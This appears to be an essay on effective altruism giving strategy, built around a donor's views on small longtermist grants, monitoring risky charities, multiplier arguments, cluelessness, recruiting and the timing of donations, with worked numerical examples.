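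Complaints about transparency continued. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the departing chair wrote in August 2023 that the community had fairly little insight into how the fund operated. In *Review of Past Grants*, a later critic examined a $100,000 grant for a video game. One commenter replied that nobody could analyse long-term projects as rigorously as GiveWell analyses global health. The commenter advised donors who needed that rigour to stick to global health, while guessing that they would do far less good there. This is a fair answer to a demand for precise estimates, but donors still need some way to notice that a project is failing.

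### The case for small grants

A manager of the LTFF defended the fund in late 2024, about a month before Gordon-Brown's answer. The manager argued that somebody has to fund early-stage researchers and unusual projects, and that almost nobody else did so on a reasonable scale. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and other programmes opened only briefly or avoided research on catastrophic risks. The fund could also pay for researchers outside the AI companies, who might feel freer to criticise those companies. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million would pay for roughly ten people, which the manager considered close to the minimum for doing the job properly.

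Both sides can accept that small grants take a lot of work to evaluate for their size. Gordon-Brown sees that as a reason to give elsewhere. The manager could reply that this work also deters large funders, so some very good small projects go unfunded. Who is right depends on how much better those projects are than an institution's next best use of the money, and neither side offered an estimate. The manager also conceded that being a grantee was often quite a poor experience, and expected mentors and a more structured organisation to help. The fund was already making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers and more to people who had finished a training programme.

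EA Funds paused its grantmaking in June and July 2025, and the LTFF closed the following year. In EA Funds' closing announcement, the departing lead said that many of the grants he had been most excited about were legally complicated, partly because they went to individuals. These grants had taken up a disproportionate amount of time, and he had begun to let this affect which grants he would consider. But he did not think a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He worried more that grantmakers would miss important ideas, especially if they had little recent experience of the work itself. The LTFF had therefore relied mostly on part-time grantmakers.

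About $2.8 million of its remaining money was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started. Funders there choose which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give each. One reader welcomed the plan but expected that many recipients would still be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

The remaining $0.9 million or so was seed money for the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and was hiring a second grantmaker when it launched. EA Funds expects the fund's grants to be mostly below $150,000 and still accepts applications from individuals. But it now argues for small grants mainly as a way to build institutions, because it expects a great deal of new money for AI safety and thinks the field has too few organisations to spend it. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether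 a founder runs a pilot. EA Funds expects most of the grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few great successes to make up for the rest.

### Risks that Gordon-Brown would take

Gordon-Brown is sometimes willing to lose money in this way. In a comment on the Forum as AGB, he imagined a new charity with a 40% chance of being twice as good as what donors currently fund at the margin, and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. On average, each dollar it received would do only 80 cents' worth of good. He would very likely want someone to start it anyway, provided they could find out whether it was working and would stop if it wasn't.

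Suppose a trial costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of doing $200,000 worth of good. On average it does $80,000 worth of good, $20,000 less than giving the money elsewhere. If it succeeds, donors can move another $1 million to the charity, where it does $2 million worth of good. That is a 40% chance of a $1 million gain, or $400,000 in expectation.

| What donors do after the trial | Expected gain or loss |
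|---|---|
| Give nothing more, whatever the result | −$20,000 |
| Give $1 million only if the charity works | +$380,000 |
| Give $1 million whatever the result | −$220,000 |

Monitoring can be worthwhile even when it is quite poor. Suppose donors always recognise a success but mistake a failure for a success with probability f. The expected gain is then $380,000 − $600,000 × f, which is positive as long as f is below about 63%. With perfect monitoring, a one in twelve chance of success would be enough to break even. Gordon-Brown said he could imagine supporting charities with a much lower average value than 80 cents per dollar if the possible success was large enough.

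The calculation assumes that the charity can use ten times as much money as the trial cost and remain just as good. A bednet charity might manage this, but a researcher on a one-off grant can't usefully spend ten times their salary. If the research goes well, most of the benefit has to come in other ways, for example when an organisation hires the researcher or other people build on the results. This helps explain how Gordon-Brown can support risky new charities and still dislike grants to individuals.

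He thought monitoring was rarely basically impossible, and accepted that the case against starting would be clearer if it were. AI safety research may be one of the harder areas to monitor, since MIRI kept much of its work private and the value of that work depended on how AI would develop. But the LTFF sometimes managed to monitor its grants. In 2019 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked for $150,000, and Habryka recommended only $70,000 because nobody was running it full-time. A year later it had a full-time leader and he was happy with its progress, so he recommended another $65,000. Wage supported a $68,200 grant for research at Rethink Priorities partly because it published its results, which would help the community decide whether to stop funding it.

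As a donor, Gordon-Brown has generally been very happy to make risky donations to founders he trusts to monitor their own work and to stop or change course when they should. When he doesn't trust them to do this, he usually gives nothing.

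## Choosing between causes, other donors' plans and the right time to give

Gordon-Brown complained in his *AMA* that some people in effective altruism had spent years trying to get him to stop donating to GiveWell's charities. One common argument for switching causes is that cause B is more than 100 times as good as cause A on some odd but not crazy assumptions, so a donor who gives those assumptions even a 1% chance should switch to B. The possible gain would make up for the 99% chance that B is worthless.

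He calls this the multiplier argument. He had seen people use it to favour longtermism or animal welfare, usually over global health. He criticised it in *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, which he wrote in a hurry in October 2024, near the end of a week-long Forum debate about animal welfare versus global health.

### The flaw in the multiplier argument

His counterexample has two causes, A and B. Each has an even chance of doing 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, independently of the other.

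| Chance | A | B | B ÷ A | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +999 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |
| Average | 500.5 | 500.5 | 250.5 | 0 |

B has a one in four chance of being 1,000 times as good as A, so B ÷ A averages 250.5 and the multiplier argument favours B. But A ÷ B has the same average, so a donor who switched to B would have an equally good reason to switch back. The mistake is to average the ratios. B ÷ A is largest when A does very little good, and averaging the ratios ignores how much good is at stake in each case. A donor who wants to do the most good should use the average difference between B and A, which is zero here.

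This is closely related to the two envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to hold double or half your amount, which averages 1.25 times what you have. So you should apparently swap, whichever one you picked.

The argument works if A is worth the same on every set of assumptions, because dividing by A's value then only changes the units. Gordon-Brown thinks this is close enough to true for many comparisons, especially between causes that people judge by the same moral outlook. But how close it is matters a great deal. Suppose B is 100 times as good as A if the odd assumptions are true, and worthless if they are false.

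| Value of A if the assumptions are false, compared with its value if they are true | Credence in the assumptions needed to favour B |
|---|---|
| The same | 1% |
| 10 times as high | 9% |
| 100 times as high | 50% |
| 1,000 times as high | 91% |

Much of the uncertainty about longtermist giving is factual, such as whether a grant would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A bednet prevents about as many malaria deaths whether or not the grant would, so the multiplier argument roughly works as long as the grant is unlikely to do harm, which isn't guaranteed. A commenter on the Forum post *If you value future people, why do you consider near term effects?* thought AI safety work could backfire by drawing attention to AI and speeding up its development, but still expected it to be very valuable on average. The argument is less reliable when donors are unsure which moral theory is right, because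 the value of saving a life today may also depend on the theory. So Gordon-Brown's post gives longtermists a reason to check their calculations, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to give as they do.

He applied the point mainly to animals. Rethink Priorities had estimated that a chicken's experiences matter roughly as much as a human's, and he found it very credible that helping chickens would then be over 100 times as good as helping people. But the estimate assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. He gives to save lives mostly because he is confident that the people want to live, though he is much less sure how much pleasure and suffering their lives contain.

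In his example, hedonism has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, global health does 1 unit of good and animal welfare does 500. If it is false, global health does 1,000 and animal welfare does 1. Global health therefore does more good on average, 500.5 units against 250.5, and animal welfare does more only when the chance of hedonism exceeds about two thirds. He told one reader that he had meant 50% to be generous. The last animal advocate he had asked put it at 20% to 40%, and he was fairly sure that his own figure was lower.

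These figures depend on how many units a life is worth under each theory, and there is no agreed way to compare value across moral theories. Gordon-Brown was relying on intuition when he suggested that more is at stake if hedonism is false, and he admitted to being out of his depth philosophically. He also accepted that people who think a human life is worth about the same on any theory can safely follow the multiplier argument.

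One commenter, Michael, replied that animals have desires too, and so may matter a great deal even if hedonism is false. Gordon-Brown answered with the experience machine, a thought experiment in which people can plug into a device that gives them endless pleasure. Many refuse because they would lose everything else they care about. He thought severe pain was bad partly because it also takes away things people care about, such as friends and hobbies. He leans towards common-sense morality when his numbers seem to leave out something morally important, and this made him less willing to trade human lives for animal welfare.

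He also thought donors were comparing the wrong charities. Most animal charities rely on advocacy, so he would compare them with advocacy for global health, such as persuading other people to donate. He estimated that an extra dollar to Giving What We Can does about ten times as much good as a dollar to a typical GiveWell charity. After this and one other adjustment, animal welfare was only about 3.3 times as effective as global health if hedonism is true, though he still guessed that it was ahead. The tenfold figure is open to doubt because, as another Forum user has pointed out, Giving What We Can's own evaluation measured only the average return, and an extra dollar could bring in a dollar or less.

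### Side effects and cluelessness

A donation to one cause can also affect another. In the Forum post *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, Vasco estimated that the suffering the average person caused farmed birds and aquatic animals in 2022 was 15.5 times as great as that person's own happiness. Saving a life might therefore do more harm than good in the near term. Vasco wanted GiveWell and AIM to explain why they ignored this effect and, until someone had investigated it further, to support only projects that were beneficial after counting farmed animals.

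Gordon-Brown replied that donors who care about both people and animals can do better by splitting their money. Instead of giving $100 to a second-best human charity with better effects on animals, they can give $90 to the best human charity and $10 to the best animal charity. People and animals both gain from the split if the second-best charity does less than 90% as much for people as the best human charity, and less than 10% as much for animals as the best animal charity. The second condition seems easy to meet, since Vasco calculated that donors could offset the harm from a grant by giving less than 1% of its value to the best animal charities. Vasco agreed about the split, but thought the $90 might still go to something with better side effects.

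Gordon-Brown also asked why anyone should count farmed animals but not wild ones. More people means more farmland and fewer wild animals, so counting wild animals could reverse the advice. Vasco had estimated that saving a life affects wild animals about 1,150 times as much as it affects humans, but he found it very unclear whether wild animals' lives were good or bad. Gordon-Brown thought a donor who honestly insisted on avoiding any plausible chance of serious harm would end up doing nothing. He would rather pick a clear good, such as saving lives or ending factory farming, and pursue it. If a side effect is worrying enough, addressing it can become a second goal with its own share of the money.

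He supported this by quoting a comment he had written during the Covid pandemic about a similar worry among longtermists. In *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that we have almost no evidence about most of the effects we ought to care about. She called this problem cluelessness and said she didn't know the answer to it.

Cluelessness can be simple or complex. *If you value future people, why do you consider near term effects?* illustrates the simple kind with a chat in the street, which may change who is born later and so alter the whole future. We have no more reason to expect a new Stalin than a new Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat helped to prevent famines, so the possibilities cancel out. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, faster economic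 growth may make people more patient and cooperative, but it may also worsen climate change. The post concluded that people who care about future generations should choose charities by their long-term effects, although its author has since called parts of it overconfident or confused.

Gordon-Brown thought this had almost no bearing on where to give. Suppose a donor finds that the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets raise economic growth, and that this growth matters more for the future than the deaths the nets prevent. The donor should then look for whatever raises growth most, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if that turned out to be a charity chosen for preventing child deaths. He accepted that people should be longtermists if they think the future matters enormously, believe they can predictably improve it and want to do the most good. He thought the real disagreements were about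 those assumptions, particularly whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead without feedback.

Another reader objected that cluelessness should trouble bednet donors even if they can't improve the far future. Gordon-Brown replied that donors can ignore the far future if bednets make it neither better nor worse on average, but that if bednets do affect it on average, people can influence the far future and should look for the best way to do so.

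A third possibility is that the long-term effects have no meaningful average. One reader suggested using ranges. An action worth between 100 and 105 is clearly better than one worth between 5 and 50, but neither is clearly better or worse than one worth between 1 and 1,000, so the three can't all be ranked. Gordon-Brown was unconvinced because he has money to donate and must do something with it, so he has to compare the options anyway.

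A comment under *If you value future people* contains a harder objection to ignoring what we can't predict. Someone who counts only the known benefit to the person saved, and treats everything else as zero, would favour saving the life. But someone else could count only the known harm to the chickens that this person will eat next year, and oppose it. The method gives no reason to prefer the first choice. Gordon-Brown pointed out that in all the Covid debates he had followed in and around EA, nobody had cited cluelessness as a reason to doubt that vaccines or testing did good. That suggests few people take the worry seriously in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection.

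### Recruits whose priorities change

Donors can also leave some of the choice of cause to other people. Commenting as AGB, Gordon-Brown said changing priorities were a reason to do more recruiting for effective altruism, in reply to someone who thought they were a reason to do less.

In his example, someone in 2015 can work for a year on cause P or spend the year recruiting, which brings in two years of work that nobody would otherwise have done. By 2020 the recruiter has moved to cause Q, which is ten times as good as P, but only a quarter of the recruits have followed. That leaves six months of work on Q, which is worth five years on P, so recruiting did five times as much good as a year of direct work.

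He ignored the recruits who stayed with P. He conceded that the result would reverse if 99% dropped out, but he found that implausible. The table shows how much good the year spent recruiting did, measured in years of work on P.

| Recruits who move to Q | If the others stop contributing | If the others keep working on P |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2.2 |

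In the example, recruiting would therefore still be the better option with attrition much higher than Gordon-Brown's 75%. It falls behind only if fewer than one in 20 recruits move and most of the rest give up altogether. The result depends at least as much on the assumption that a year of recruiting brings in two years of work. Putz, another Forum user, set out the case for recruiting by assuming a 40-year career, so that a one in 40 chance of attracting somebody equally able would be enough to break even. He thought the true threshold might be nearer one in ten. Gordon-Brown's two years correspond to a one in 20 chance, which would be too low if the threshold is one in ten.

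The recruits must also still have most of their work ahead of them when the better cause appears. *If you value future people* treats AI and biological risks as more urgent because they could soon leave the world stuck in a terrible state. People who expect that to happen within a few years would find recruits who need years of training less useful.

### Other donors' plans

Gordon-Brown spends about 50 hours a year deciding where to give. He uses about half of that time to check whether the case for each cause has changed, for example because a big new funder has moved in. Other funders matter because a donation to a charity that a large foundation would have funded anyway mostly saves the foundation money. The donation's real effect is whatever the foundation does with the savings.

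Gordon-Brown and his wife ran into the same problem when they tried controlling half of their donation budget each. They noticed that either could game the arrangement by predicting what the other would do. For example, if one planned to give their half to bednets and the other wanted the household's money split evenly between bednets and animals, the second could get that split by giving their own half entirely to animals. The couple now mostly discuss their donations and decide together.

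Gordon-Brown thought his best donations in expectation were the early ones to 80,000 Hours and Charity Science, when his money was a large part of each budget. Jeff Kaufman, another long-standing donor, also recalled in his own *AMA* that a lot of clearly important work used to be shockingly underfunded. Kaufman thought that once Open Philanthropy existed, he would have done more good by choosing independently than by donating through funds, but that would have taken more time and energy than he was willing to spend.

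### Giving now or later

The reader who asked Gordon-Brown about timing was inclined to invest some money in 2025 and donate it later. Interest rates had risen, and rising inequality might let an investor pay for more people's work in future. The reader had also seen that donors like Gordon-Brown were still giving after 11 years. But other funders might take the best opportunities first, the investments might fail, and early donations can produce returns of their own, for instance if bednets help a local economy grow.

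Gordon-Brown said that his annual risk of value drift, or no longer wanting to give as he does now, was higher than the return he expected from shares after inflation. He didn't put a number on either. If, for example, shares return 5% a year and the risk is 7%, £100 becomes £163 after ten years, but there is only a 48% chance that he still wants to donate it, so charities receive £79 on average.

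One reader asked whether he could solve this with a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. That would stop him from keeping the money, but he might still change his mind about which charities deserve it.

A donor's change of mind can also be an improvement, and in that case his recruitment example counts against giving early. If a cause ten times as good appears within five years, a donor who waited can fund it. On the same assumptions about returns and drift, the invested money would do about nine times as much good on average as an immediate gift to the old cause, compared with five times for the year of recruiting. So whether to wait depends partly on how fast a donor expects priorities to improve.

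Gordon-Brown's own experience favours giving early. He has never come close to wishing he had invested the money he donated five or ten years before. Shares did very well in that time, but charities needed the money more. In the *AMA*, he quoted William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who recalled that the organisation's first salaries were £15,000 a year and that it could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire life savings.

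Gordon-Brown didn't know whether he would feel the same in 2034 about the donations he was making in 2024. He thought that would depend mostly on what Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, did with its money, and on how well EA attracted other donors. If a lot of new money arrives, an extra pound will probably do less good later, which is a reason to give now. But in the discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a commenter who expected large donations from people in the AI industry worried that charities would hesitate to do anything that might upset those donors. Money from someone with no stake in the industry, such as a trader, could then be unusually useful to a charity that wanted to criticise the industry.
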